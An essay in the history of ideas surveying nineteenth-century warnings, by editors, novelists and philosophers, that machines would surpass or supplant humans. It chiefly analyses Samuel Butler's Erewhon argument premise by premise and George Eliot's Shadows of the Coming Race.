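# Early Non-Technical Warnings That Machines Would Surpass Human Intelligence

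## What machines had done when the warnings were given

From the 1840s to the 1980s, people with no training in computing warned in public that machines would one day surpass the human mind. They included newspaper editors, novelists, philosophers, priests and spiritual teachers, and they disagreed about what to fear. Some expected machines to become a new ruling form of life. Others thought people would hand over their decisions or let their own minds weaken, and the Indian-born spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti held that human thought was already mechanical. For most of this period, machines could do very little that anyone would call thinking, so how much weight a warning deserves depends partly on what its author had seen a machine do.

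One of the earliest warnings appeared in 1847 in the *Primitive Expounder*, a religious paper in Michigan. Its editor had picked up an item from the *Common School Advocate*, whose editor, travelling to Cincinnati, had met a man demonstrating a calculating machine. When the man turned a crank, the machine added, subtracted, multiplied and divided correctly. He claimed that it handled fractions and higher mathematics equally well, and the *Advocate*'s editor seems to have taken his word for it. The editor thought such machines would do great harm in schools, because a pupil could get the answer "without the fatigue of mental application". The *Expounder* added that perfected machines might work out how to remedy their own defects and "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind".

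The notice probably contains the opinions of two men, which later quotation has blurred together. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, credits the whole passage to "R. Thornton" and omits the words that assign the worry about schools to the other editor. Richard Thornton edited the *Expounder* at Ann Arbor in 1844 and was still writing in it two years later, so he probably wrote the speculation.

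Harvard Divinity School Library's *Pre-1900 Universalist Journals* lists the paper as running from 1843 to 1848. Universalists were Protestants who believed that God would save everyone. In July 1845 the Daily National Pilot's *Michigan Newspapers* placed the *Expounder* at Alphadelphia, a commune that two Universalist preachers had founded the year before on the ideas of the French socialist Charles Fourier. So Thornton's paper came out for a time among people who were trying to rebuild society, though it is unclear whether this made him readier for large speculations.

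It is hard to tell how serious Thornton was. His notice is full of exclamation marks, and its only sentence about superhuman ideas is a question. In it, the machine first improves itself and only then outthinks people. The British statistician I. J. Good described the same order in the 1960s and gave a reason for it. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) quotes the passage in which he imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called the runaway progress that would follow an "intelligence explosion". Thornton did not start from such a machine, and he never explained why a device that multiplies should be able to find its own faults. In 2011, members of an online forum were still arguing about whether his notice discredits later predictions of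 the same kind.

### Three meanings of "surpass"

The word "surpass" covers three claims that are easy to run together.

To *outperform* people is to do a given mental task better than they do. In 1873, a writer in *Harper's Weekly* asked why, if machines could "so far surpass the ingenuity of miserable mortals" in one department, they could not do so in others. American Heritage's *1873 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1998) quotes the passage.

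To *supplant* people is to take over their ruling place on earth, whether or not they survive. The English writer Samuel Butler expressed this idea in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, writing that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) treats the letter as the start of a long literature.

To *make people redundant* means to leave their abilities unused, so that they lose their purpose or their skill. The man with the calculator in 1847 offered this as a selling point when he told the *Advocate*'s editor that his machine "was designed to supercede the necessity and labor of thinking".

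A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but it has no power over people. A machine can also make a skill redundant while doing the work worse than a person would, provided it is cheap. To supplant people, machines would presumably have to outperform them at something, but the early writers rarely said at what, or at how many things.

People disagreed about whether it was a loss for machines to make human mental work redundant. William Whewell, the Cambridge clergyman and philosopher who coined the word "scientist", thought it was. According to Bullock's *Charles Babbage and the Emergence of Automated Reason*, he compared mechanised calculation to a railway carriage, which takes a passenger from one station to another without his using his legs. Whewell allowed that this might suit men of business but wanted it kept out of education. Mary Everest Boole, who wrote on the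 teaching of mathematics and was the widow of the logician George Boole, took nearly the opposite view. She called calculation and reasoning work "not for human souls, but for clever combinations of iron and wood", in a remark that appears in MIT Technology Review's *Fearsome Machines* (2017). If a machine could do the work faster, she thought people should do it by hand only for exercise.

### Who counts as non-technical

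A non-technical warning is a public statement that machines will surpass people in intelligence, made by someone who neither built nor studied computing machines. This definition excludes some of the most famous warnings, which came from specialists. Alan Turing, whose 1936 paper set out the theory of the general-purpose computer, wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them at some stage to take control. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), spent much of his later career warning about automation. I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Their warnings drew on knowledge of the machines that an editor or a novelist did not have.

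Technical and non-technical warnings overlapped. In the same 1951 passage, as Danaylov quotes it, Turing, a founder of computer science, said that machines would take control in the way the satirical novelist Butler had described in *Erewhon*. Specialists also disagreed among themselves. *Scientists in silico?* contrasts Good's argument with a joke by Bertram Bowden, an early British promoter of computers, that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method.

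### From machine tools to expert systems

Three years before the notice in the *Expounder*, the future British prime minister Benjamin Disraeli published the novel *Coningsby*. Its narrator, looking over industrial Manchester, declares that "the mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines", and finds the sight awful as well as curious. Visitors could already see this happening, since workshops used machine tools to cut parts for other machines. Disraeli did not claim that machines would become intelligent. Taylor and Dorin place the remark in a period of growing unease about machinery that multiplies itself. Butler's later argument combined the idea of machines making machines with evolution by natural selection, which reached the public only in 1858 and 1859.

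Arithmetic was the first mental work that machines took over, and people had already reduced it to steps that required no thought. In France from 1792, Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of huge mathematical tables by dividing the work among three groups. Five or six eminent mathematicians simplified the formulas, a second group of competent mathematicians turned them into sums, and about eighty mostly unskilled workers only added and subtracted. These workers got correct results without understanding them, and Bullock notes that their success had already weakened the belief that no mental activity could be mechanical.

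The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the work of that bottom level. It relied on regular patterns in the differences between a table's entries. For example, the gaps between the squares 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the last. A machine that starts with the square 0, the gap 1 and the constant 2 can therefore produce every later square by addition alone, repeatedly adding the gap to the square and then 2 to the gap. Longer formulas need more columns of differences, but still only addition. Babbage never finished the engine, but a fragment he had assembled by 1833 worked, and according to *Calculating Engines* he was content to let people judge his invention by it.

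Babbage used the working portion of his engine to surprise his guests. He could set it to count upward by ones for a long time and then jump without his touching it. In the example Bullock gives, the engine reaches 100,000 and goes on from 200,000. Babbage had a theological purpose: he wanted to show, in a treatise of 1837, that an apparent miracle might be the output of an unchanging law. But his guests had also seen a machine follow its settings exactly and still do something they had confidently predicted it would not do, although Babbage, who had arranged the jump, expected it.

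Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which he never built, would have run on punched cards. Ada Lovelace, who published notes on it in 1843, thought it might act on things other than numbers and, for example, compose music. But the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea, whose account of the engine she was translating, thought it could calculate but not reason, and that it could not arrive at a result by "trial and guess-work".

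In April 1845, visitors to the Egyptian Hall in Piccadilly, London, could pay a shilling to see a machine that composed Latin verse. *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (2023) describes the device, called the Eureka, which Clark had spent 13 years on. Each pull of a lever started the clockwork, played the national anthem and displayed a new line of hexameter, letter by letter, behind small windows. The machine could form over 26 million different lines, one of which translates roughly as "wicked words at home connect evil crimes". Clark had built correct metre and grammar into the mechanism, but whether a line made sense was left to chance.

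In *Harper's Weekly* of 7 June 1873, a writer recalled an interview with Babbage, who had died in October 1871. Babbage had said that calculating machines might carry out the most complex processes of mathematics, and might even discover perfect play at chess, which generations of players had failed to find. The writer was shaken, and wondered whether *Erewhon* was so far wrong that men and machines would change places, with machines employing "mannery" where men now employ machinery. The writer was generalising from one kind of skill to all the others, and even that one was hypothetical in 1873, since the evidence for it was Babbage's forecast about a machine that nobody had built.

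In 1870 the economist William Stanley Jevons described a "logical piano" that he believed could do most of the thinking in a logical deduction. It handled four terms, each either present or absent, which gave sixteen possible combinations. When the user played the premise "all A are B" on the keys, the machine struck out every combination that had A without B. The combinations left after the last premise were consistent with all the premises, and the user read the conclusion from them. Jevons could not mechanise the judgment that two terms mean the same thing, such as "London" and "capital of England". In 1880 the logician John Venn described a more general limitation. He argued that logical work has four steps (stating the facts in logical language, putting the statements into a form a machine can use, combining them, and interpreting the result) and that a machine could help only with the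 third.

Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, had already imagined a way past such limits. In a paper of about 1867, he described a mechanical brain made of wheels and connecting bands. A band tightened whenever the two wheels it joined moved together, so the device would learn to associate things that happened together. It might also build slightly varied copies of itself, and those best suited to their surroundings would last longest. Marshall read the paper to a small Cambridge discussion club and offered the device as a model of the mind. The paper was not published until 1994, so it is unlikely to have alarmed anyone. No machine the Victorians had built improved at a task by practising it.

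The American computer ENIAC, completed in 1945, could perform about 5,000 additions a second. A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out, and changing the list changes what the machine does. In machine learning, programmers leave part of the program's behaviour unspecified, and the program determines that part by adjusting its own numbers using examples or results. A large language model is a machine-learning system that developers train to predict text, after which it can converse, write, reason and program.

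Arthur Samuel of IBM gave an early demonstration of machine learning with a checkers program. It scored each position by features such as the number of pieces, looked several moves ahead, and changed the weight of each feature when later positions showed that its first score had been off. Samuel reported in 1959 that a program could learn in eight to ten hours of play to beat the person who wrote it. For the expert systems that companies bought in the 1980s, engineers instead interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which the computer applied to each new case, such as a patient's infection or a customer's order. These programs could match specialists on a narrow problem, but most did not learn from the cases they handled.

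| Machine | What it could do | Warning from about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Crank-turned calculators, 1840s | The four operations of arithmetic | *Primitive Expounder*, 1847 |
| Babbage's engines, 1820s to 1871, never completed | Tabulate formulas by repeated addition (working fragment only) | *Harper's Weekly*, 1873 |
| Jevons's logical piano, 1870 | Draw conclusions from premises with up to four terms | Butler's *Erewhon*, 1872 |
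| First electronic computers, 1945 to 1951 | Thousands of arithmetical steps a second, under a program | The French friar Dominique Dubarle, 1948; Turing, 1951 (specialist) |
| Samuel's checkers program, 1950s | Improve through play | Wiener, 1960 (specialist) |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Apply specialists' rules to a narrow class of cases | Krishnamurti, early 1980s |

The rows pair machines and warnings by date, but the machine did not always prompt the warning. Thornton was responding to a calculator and the *Harper's* writer to Babbage, and Wiener discussed Samuel's program directly. Butler, however, argued from clocks and steam engines, whose rapid improvement impressed him, rather than from Jevons's piano.

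## Samuel Butler: machines as humanity's successors

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he first argued that machines would take over from people. He had left Cambridge in 1859, refused to become a clergyman and emigrated. Soon after he landed, he read Charles Darwin's *Origin of Species*, and in December 1862 he defended it in a dialogue in the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. According to the editor's notes to Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a copy reached Darwin, who did not know who had written it but found its account of his theory so clear that he sent it to an English editor. Butler told Darwin in 1865 that he knew nothing of natural history, and he admitted in print that he knew too little about machinery to classify it.

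In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in the *Press* on 13 June 1863 and signed Cellarius, Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth. He answered that people were already building it. He expanded the letter for a London paper in 1865, and again for his novel *Erewhon*, which came out in late March 1872 and sold its first edition in about three weeks. The novel's narrator crosses a mountain range and finds a people who destroyed their more recent machines about four hundred years earlier, after a professor wrote a treatise to prove that machines would supplant them. The narrator translates long extracts from the treatise over three chapters. The fullest version of Butler's argument therefore comes from an invented professor in a satire, which is one reason scholars still disagree about how much of it Butler believed.

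### The argument, premise by premise

The succession argument is Butler's case that machines improve faster than living things, without visible limit, and so will supplant humans. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Consciousness once arose from matter that had none, so it could arise again in machines.
2. Machines are changing far faster than plants and animals, including people.
3. People breed machines for improvement, and believe it is in their interest to go on doing so.
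4. Nobody can see a limit to the improvement.
5. So machines will in time overtake people and take their ruling place.

In *The Book of the Machines*, the professor's treatise begins with the young earth, a "hot round ball with a crust gradually cooling". An observer who knew no physical science would have said that consciousness could never arise there, but it did. The professor infers that some new kind of mind may yet appear, as different from ours as an animal's is from a vegetable's.

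He has established only a possibility. His imagined observer knows no science, so we can learn from the observer's mistake what ignorant people fail to foresee, but little about what matter can do. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects on different grounds that the professor treats nature as if it had once worked by other rules, while scientific method assumes that the processes we observe now have always operated. This seems too harsh, because the same laws could have produced consciousness as soon as matter fell into the right arrangement, and the professor's argument requires only that.

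He supports the point with a dilemma about a potato. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window. If that is a low form of consciousness, a steam engine may have a little too. If it is only chemistry, then human beings descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way. He also argues that people are less free than they suppose. An engine driver stops the train where his employers have told him to because they supply him with food and warmth, much as the engine runs for as long as it has coal and water. Atmore reads the potato passage as a deliberate reduction to absurdity, and it is funny, but anyone who accepts that minds evolved from mindless matter still needs a further reason to say that machines could never have them.

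Butler's argument may not require machines to be conscious. In 1863 he wrote that people were giving machines a self-regulating power that would be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". A machine could presumably use that power to rule without feeling anything, and George Eliot imagined such machines in 1879.

The professor argues that machines are developing quickly compared with conscious life. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and points to how far machines have advanced in the last thousand. If the twenty million years were a single day, that thousand would be its last four seconds. He adds that the world may well last another twenty million years, and suggests that machines could become almost anything in that time.

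These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A rate needs a distance as well as a time, and the professor gives only times. He has no unit for measuring how far a locomotive has come from a cart, or a man from a mollusc. His choice of a thousand years also favours his argument. In 1863 Butler traced the whole "mechanical kingdom" back to the lever, which he compared with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest steamship afloat. A count that started with the lever would include many thousands of years in which tools hardly changed. The recent speed would remain, however, and the professor says that he fears no existing machine, only the speed with which machines are turning into something else.

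Butler also explained why machines developed so quickly. In nature, small differences appear in each generation and the struggle for life removes the worse ones. He wrote in 1863 that people select machines for their usefulness, keeping what works and scrapping what does not, more promptly than nature does but with more mistakes. They also aim at an improvement before they make it. In *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, Allen (2023) describes this as evolution by effort and need, as in the theory of the French naturalist Lamarck, rather than by the selection of chance variations.

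Selection by people does not by itself lead machines towards supremacy, as Butler's favourite example, the tobacco pipe, shows. He noticed a small knob under the bowl of his pipe and explained it as a rudimentary organ. Early pipes had a broad flat foot there so that the hot bowl could rest on a table without marking it, and the foot shrank to a useless bump as smokers stopped using it. Pipes therefore descend with modification under human selection, but they gain no ability to rule people. Butler has to show that people breed machines for the abilities that would let a machine take charge, and his evidence is the self-acting parts of the steam engine. The professor mentions the way the engine oils itself, and its governor, a spinning device that closes the steam valve when the engine runs too fast and opens it when the engine slows.

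### Why speed does not prove growth without limit

The weakest step is the claim about limits. The professor writes that "there seem no limits to the results of accumulated improvements" if machines go on descending with modification. Butler had argued the same way about animals. In the 1862 dialogue, the character who defends Darwin tells a doubter that he may not reject the theory unless he can show a limit to how far species vary. This puts the burden of proof on the doubter, which was fairly reasonable for species because Darwin also had fossils, breeding records and the distribution of living animals as evidence that large changes had already happened. Butler had only the trend of past improvement as evidence that machines could outthink people.

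Fast growth often runs into a limit, and the steam engine, the machine Butler wrote about most, had one. Physicists had worked out by the 1850s that a heat engine can turn only a certain fraction of its heat into work. The greatest possible fraction is 1 minus the ratio of the temperature at which the engine gives off heat to the temperature at which it takes heat in, both measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 450 kelvin (177°C) and gives it off at 300 kelvin (27°C) can convert at most a third of it, however well its makers build it. A plot of steam engine efficiency from 1712 to 1872 would have shown a steep climb and no sign of this limit.

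Butler foresaw part of this objection. In the middle chapter, *The Machines*, the professor considers whether steam engines will change little from now on because nobody is likely to improve their main parts. He calls this "too good to be true". He expects engineers to adapt the engine to endless new purposes, and thinks its piston and flywheel may outlast the use of steam. This is a fair answer, since a limit on one kind of machine doesn't limit machines in general, but it assumes that a new kind will appear each time an old one stops improving.

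He could also have used a weaker premise. Suppose that human ability, at whatever tasks decide who rules, stays at about some level *h*, and that machine ability climbs towards a ceiling *M*. Machines overtake people if *M* is greater than *h*, even if *M* is finite. The professor partly recognises this. He wonders whether children will one day learn the differential calculus from their nurses as they now learn to speak, decides that this is not probable, and concludes that people cannot count on keeping pace. But the speed of progress affects how soon machines get near *M* and is not evidence of how high *M* is.

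Butler gave a few examples of tasks at which machines already outperformed people. His professor boasts of calculating engines that "never drop a figure" and looms that never drop a stitch, and says that no prizeman at an Erewhonian college can match the engines at sums. The professor admits that a machine's range is narrow and that it copes badly with the unexpected, but he replies that machines are still in their infancy and that each year's models handle more emergencies than the last. In 1872 a locomotive's whistle still needed another driver to hear it, but he thinks that machines might come to do their own hearing and develop a speech "as intricate as our own". Butler had thus shown that machines surpassed people at arithmetic and weaving, and he assumed that they would do so at everything else. The *Harper's Weekly* writer who heard Babbage on chess extrapolated in the same way a year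 later.

### The objections Butler answered

The professor raises several objections to his own case, some of them strongly. One is that machines exist only to serve and are scrapped when they stop being useful, so they owe their existence to human wants and must always be man's inferiors. The professor replies that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". As proof, he asks the reader to imagine that every machine disappeared at once, even knives and clothes, along with all knowledge of how to make more and all food that machines had produced. He says humanity would die out in six weeks, apart from a few stragglers who would become "worse than monkeys". He also suspects that the people who spend their lives looking after machines, such as stokers, miners, coal merchants and the crews of coal ships, outnumber those who look after people.

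However, depending on machines is different from being ruled by them. The professor says that civilisation needs its machines almost as much as the body needs air, but air does not govern people, even though they would die much sooner without it. In his 1863 letter, Butler had stressed that the dependence ran both ways, and that machines would fare at least as badly without people as people would without animals. To show that machines would rule people, he needs to explain why people could not steer the machines they depend on.

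In what is probably the best part of the treatise, the professor argues that competition drives machines to improve. Animals improve, he says, because they struggle with one another and the weaker die. Machines cannot struggle, so people do it for them. He warns that anyone who fails to encourage good machines and discard bad ones "is left behind in the race of competition", and will be uncomfortable and perhaps die. For example, if one of two mill owners buys a faster loom, he can sell cloth for less, and his rival has to buy the same loom or close. If both buy it, neither gains on the other, but the mills now have better looms and the loom-makers have money to design the next one. Even if an owner wished that looms would stop improving, he would be ruined if he were the only one to stop buying them.

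The professor describes this as the cunning of the machines, which "serve that they may rule". The cunning is a figure of speech, since the process does not require any machine to want anything. Some modern writers on AI make a similar evolutionary argument. Taylor and Dorin point out that in *Erewhon* market economics drives the joint evolution of people and machines, with the machines living on their makers somewhat as parasites do. In the professor's view, people accept this bargain because they put their material interests above their spiritual ones. Competition keeps anyone from stopping alone, but it still allows an agreement that binds everybody, and the Erewhonians make one. It may have helped that they lived behind mountains, apparently without a foreign rival who could profit by keeping the machines.

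Butler most enjoyed the objection that machines cannot reproduce. The professor grants that nobody will see two steam engines marry and have young. But he argues that any system for reproduction is a reproductive system, and most machines are made with the help of other machines. To the reply that people have to do the making, he answers that red clover cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet no one concludes that clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way.

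The professor anticipates the objection that a thimble neither came from a thimble nor will ever make one. He replies that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either, since it lays an egg that becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis. Most ants and bees leave breeding to a few members of the colony. He argues that an engine is more like a city than a single animal. Each of its parts has its own "special breeders" in the workshops, and another department puts the parts together. He also cites a precedent for sudden progress. A plough depends on the stomach of a horse or a man, but steam engines had recently begun to burn their own fuel, which he likens to having a stomach. He reasons that machines might also develop a way to reproduce.

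Allen calls this a beautiful rebuttal, and it does refute the idea that a thing needing outside help cannot reproduce. But the bee only carries pollen. The plan for the next clover plant is in the seed, whereas the plan for the next steam engine was in the drawings and heads of engineers, so people contributed much more than bees do. The comparison also works against Butler, because clover that depends on bees dies out where there are no bees, and on the same reasoning people could end the line of machines by declining to make more. Butler was uneasy on this point as early as 1863. He wrote that the delivery of young machines would "remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs of their own.

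The professor mentions that some people expect man's moral influence to keep machines in order, but says only that he cannot think it will ever be safe to trust much to "the moral sense of any machine", and gives no reason. In 1863 Butler had taken nearly the opposite view, predicting that machines would surpass people in self-control and be free of jealousy, avarice and impure desires. He was obviously enjoying himself there, and the calm he describes sounds like that of a thing with no wants. Neither passage contains an argument about how a machine would come to have good or bad morals.

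In *Erewhon*, the professor's opponents object that rule by machines would not matter. They say people might live under machines as dogs and horses live under people, well fed and kindly treated, since the machines would need them as servants. They argue that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, that the change will hardly come within ten thousand years, and that most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. Butler had made the comparison with domestic animals in his own voice in the 1863 letter, but here he gives it to the opponents. The professor can answer only that he shrinks from the idea with horror. He says he would feel the same horror, and lose all self-respect, if he had to believe that his remotest ancestors were anything but human.

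The professor's remark is strange because two chapters earlier he had used the descent of man from unconscious things to show that machines might become conscious. He loses that support if evolution is false, but if it is true, he should by his own account have no self-respect left. Butler almost certainly saw the humor in this. A reader who thinks human self-government matters could still reject the optimists' bargain, but would need a better reason than the professor's.

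### From war on every machine to a partial ban

Butler ends the 1863 letter by calling for "war to the death" against machines. He wants people to destroy every machine, without exception, and return to the primitive condition of the race. If this is impossible, he writes, the mischief is already done, and people have made a race of beings that they cannot destroy. The argument is neat but somewhat unfair, because no response could count against it. Even a refusal to destroy the machines would be taken as proof that people are slaves.

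By 1872 he had dropped the demand. The professor concludes from the thought experiment about extinction in six weeks that nobody can now propose completely annihilating machinery. His main example is steam, which has allowed the population to grow. Taking it away would not restore the world as it was before steam. It would be like suddenly doubling the population with no more food to go round, and he expects anarchy. He therefore argues that people should soon destroy as many machines as they can spare, because delay will only increase the suffering involved.

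He proposes to destroy all improvements of the last three hundred years and to forbid new ones. He would have preferred to go back another two hundred years but is willing to compromise. He sets a cutoff date because he thinks existing machines are harmless but fears the rate of change, so he wants to halt the process and remove its most advanced products. The rule is crude, because a machine's age is a poor guide to its danger. The Erewhonians eventually settle on 271 years, after long wrangling over a kind of mangle (a machine for pressing laundry) widely used by washerwomen. The authorities rule the mangle dangerous, and the 271-year limit just excludes it from the machines that are kept.

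Butler does not present the ban as a success. Civil wars follow in reaction to it and nearly ruin the country. Centuries later, the law still treats a new invention as equivalent to having typhus, broken machinery sits in a museum, and the authorities imprison the narrator partly because he owns a watch. The narrator, whose judgment is often poor, says the Erewhonians brought ruin on themselves because they are too ready to give up common sense for logic. The ban does last, though, and by the time of his visit violations are so rare that the authorities can be lenient with a stranger. The policy achieves its stated aim but does terrible harm, though the professor, who had predicted infinite suffering, might have said that it was worth it.

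### Machines as extra limbs

Butler also argued the opposite case. On 29 July 1865 the *Press* printed his "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken night-time study"), which he had sent from England and presented as the product of a late glass of whisky. In it he rejects "the view adopted by a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, and says it is a mistake to treat machines as living things and to expect their triumph.

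Butler argues in this essay that a machine is an extra limb that a person can put down. Other animals change through accidents over many generations, while people add to their bodies on purpose. This began when an ape picked up a stick. Carrying it helped the ape's descendants to stand upright. They then used the stick as a weapon and a lever, and their minds grew as they did more with their hands. For Butler, a modern Englishman's umbrella is an organ he puts on when it rains, and his pocket-book holds his memory. A railway train is a giant's foot that five hundred people may own at once. Butler calls man a "machinate mammal" whose body now evolves through inventions.

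In *Erewhon* a second writer makes the same case in answer to the professor, but loses the argument. The example of the spade, which lengthens the digger's forearm and turns his hand into a joint, is his. The one serious danger he sees is that machines will make people's powers so equal that the physically weak survive and pass on their weakness, until the body is a mere remnant and man is "nothing but soul and mechanism". In the novel this fear belongs to the writer who defends machines, though Taylor and Dorin report it as Butler's own. Given what the Erewhonians do to sick people, it is hard to know how far Butler shared it.

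If machines are limbs, the professor's thousand years of mechanical progress are a thousand years of human progress, and humanity has no rival to overtake it. The inequality that matters is then between people. Butler says in 1865 that the real varieties of mankind are the rich and the poor, since a rich man can attach a steamship to himself and a poor man has only his legs. He suggests measuring people by their horse-power, as the Erewhonians do, and calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen. This is satire too, but the professor's treatise hardly considers who owns the machines, which is a serious gap.

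Allen doubts whether the two Erewhonian writers really have different arguments. Both say that people and machines have shaped each other and that neither could now do without the other, but they differ over who is in control. The second writer, who calls machines limbs, is plainly right about a spade, which moves when the digger moves it. A steam engine with a governor is harder to call a limb because it adjusts itself. His own example of the train also weakens his case, because none of the five hundred passengers can steer it. The more a machine does without its user, the more it resembles the professor's servant rather than a limb. The second writer also has no answer to the argument from competition. Even if machines are limbs, the man with fewer of them still loses and will still feel obliged to acquire more.

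### Did Butler mean it?

Some reviewers of *Erewhon* thought that the machine chapters made fun of Darwin by carrying his theory to an absurd conclusion. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin, which the Darwin Correspondence Project publishes as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*. He called the idea that machines were about to supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first worked it up "for mere fun" and then put it into the novel to show how easily a clever writer can defend an absurd proposition with a little distortion and some departure from strict scientific method.

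Samuel Butler told Darwin that his target was the *Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop. The bishop had argued that the difficulties people find in revealed religion resemble those they find in nature, so anyone who accepts God as the author of nature has no good ground for rejecting revelation because of them. As Atmore explains it, this reasoning infers that two things alike in some respects are likely to be alike in others. The professor reasons the same way about engines and animals. Samuel Butler told Darwin he had hidden the target because the novel already had as much heresy in it as it could bear, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and readers think harder about a puzzle. In a preface dated 9 June 1872, he repeated that he had not meant to laugh at Darwin. He added that no reviewer had spotted the book at which such a "specious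 misuse of analogy" seemed naturally aimed, but again he did not name it.

The explanation has some support. Butler had refused ordination and had published a pamphlet against the evidence for the Resurrection in 1865, so he had reason to make fun of a classic defence of Christianity. The publication dates also suggest that he was playing with the idea of machine succession. His enlarged version of the argument appeared in London on 1 July 1865, and four weeks later he called it a mistake in "Lucubratio Ebria", published in Christchurch. In the novel, the narrator says that the professor carried the country by "his reasoning, or unreasoning". In a footnote to the last machine chapter, which Fineman (1999) copied for an online discussion in *The Book of the Machines (Butler)*, the narrator collects stories of engines that play tricks on strangers. He is careful to say that he does not believe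 the professor's theory.

There are also reasons to be wary of the letter. Butler was writing to a man he revered, who had known his father since their school days, and he was afraid of having insulted him, so he had a strong motive to call the whole thing a joke. Allen is also unconvinced by the preface, in which Butler says he had felt sure readers would miss his intention. Allen remarks that a satirist who expects this "is writing in the wrong genre". He has better evidence from 1887, when Butler wrote in his last book on evolution that everything else he had published on biology developed the chapter on machines, although he had not fully known at the time what he was driving at. Allen concludes that Butler was seriously attacking the sharp distinction between living and lifeless things. Monti, in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, thinks some passages, especially those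 on workers who spend their lives tending machines, work both as satire and as gloomy speculation, but he doubts that Butler intended them as a call to resist.

These readings can be reconciled because they concern different claims. Butler could have thought it absurd that machines were about to supplant people and still have believed that humans and machines differ only in degree. His later statements favour this interpretation. In 1901 he recalled that his other view of machines, as extra limbs, which he had set out in "Lucubratio Ebria", had led him to his theory of heredity. In *Life and Habit* he wrote that machines are how man is now varying. He held this view for the rest of his career, and I have found no sign that he ever again predicted in earnest that machines would rule.

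An argument made in jest can still be sound, because whether its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them doesn't depend on what its author believed. But since Butler didn't believe his argument, nobody can cite him as a thoughtful observer of the machines of his day who sincerely expected them to supplant humanity. Anyone who finds the argument persuasive has to defend each step without appealing to his authority.

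His letter to Darwin helps with that work because it shows where he thought the trick lay. He said he had relied on distortion and on abandoning strict method, and in the preface he wrote of the misuse of analogy. The suspect steps are those that rely on a likeness between engines and animals, such as the engine's stomach and the bee that helps it breed. The argument from competition doesn't rely on that likeness. It describes what a mill owner will do when his rival buys a better loom, and it would hold even if no machine were ever alive.

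## George Eliot: superior machines without consciousness

In George Eliot's *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), the narrator imagines machines that take over the earth without feeling anything, and he thinks they would work better that way. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, the English novelist who wrote *Middlemarch*. This is the second-to-last chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, a set of essays narrated by an invented scholar. He argues with a friend called Trost (German for "consolation"), who is sure that our world will one day be the best one possible.

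### The narrator against Trost

Trost likes to say that machinery will soon do the ugly work by which many people earn their bread. The narrator finds this less comforting than Trost intends, because Trost expects machines to do so much that the humbler jobs might disappear while some people are still unfit for anything higher. Educated people also do some higher jobs carelessly, so a machine might not have to be very good to replace them.

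The narrator has seen a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold sovereigns one at a time and sends each to the right or the left. The machine was real, and the literary scholar Helen Small writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the Bank had used it regularly since 1866. He has also heard of needles that record how quick a person is, and of "a machine for drawing the right conclusion". *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) identifies this last machine as Jevons's logical piano. The narrator expects someone to improve it into an automaton for finding true premises. But the piano's user had to supply the premises, and a better piano would not help anyone learn whether a premise such as "all swans are white" is true, because that requires looking at swans.

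Even so, these devices make him wonder whether "steely organisms" will replace people, doing everything they do without the mistakes. Trost replies that machines are our slaves, that we have to interpret the reports they bring us, and that each new machine requires new human skill to build, supply and read it. He describes machines as more powerful limbs and finer fingertips, much as Butler had in 1865. The German philosopher Ernst Kapp had argued in 1877 that tools are projections of human organs, though Small found no record that Eliot knew his book. Trost says machines depend on us ("When we cease, they cease") and concludes that they cannot replace us.

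The narrator answers with Trost's own frequent claim that machines need less attention as they improve. If so, Trost can't treat their present dependence as permanent. They might come to supply and repair themselves, and even reproduce. This is a good reply, but it only shows that Trost has not ruled the possibility out. A machine that needs half as much attention every ten years still needs some, and the narrator has no evidence that the amount will ever reach zero.

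The narrator then imagines a parliament of machines. One member, descended from electric batteries, sends a powerful current into another, descended from the cutting tools of Sheffield, "entirely without animosity", and the discharge settles the budget. Trost angrily replies that mankind "will and must" remain the nervous centre of all machinery, and that finer machines will produce finer thinking in the people they set free. If pressing a brass button could clean the streets of London, he argues, many minds could turn to higher things. He adds that machines create so much new work that minds far stronger than the narrator's would need many generations to exhaust it.

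None of this answers the narrator's worry. Trost asserts his "will and must" without supporting it, and having plenty of work to do does not guarantee that people will do it. In his own example, the machines supply the "high speculations" and people enjoy them, so he already has machines doing much of the thinking. He also never says what will happen to the street cleaners who have no taste for speculation, although the narrator raised that problem at the start. Monti describes Trost's outlook as bourgeois and paternalistic, which seems fair.

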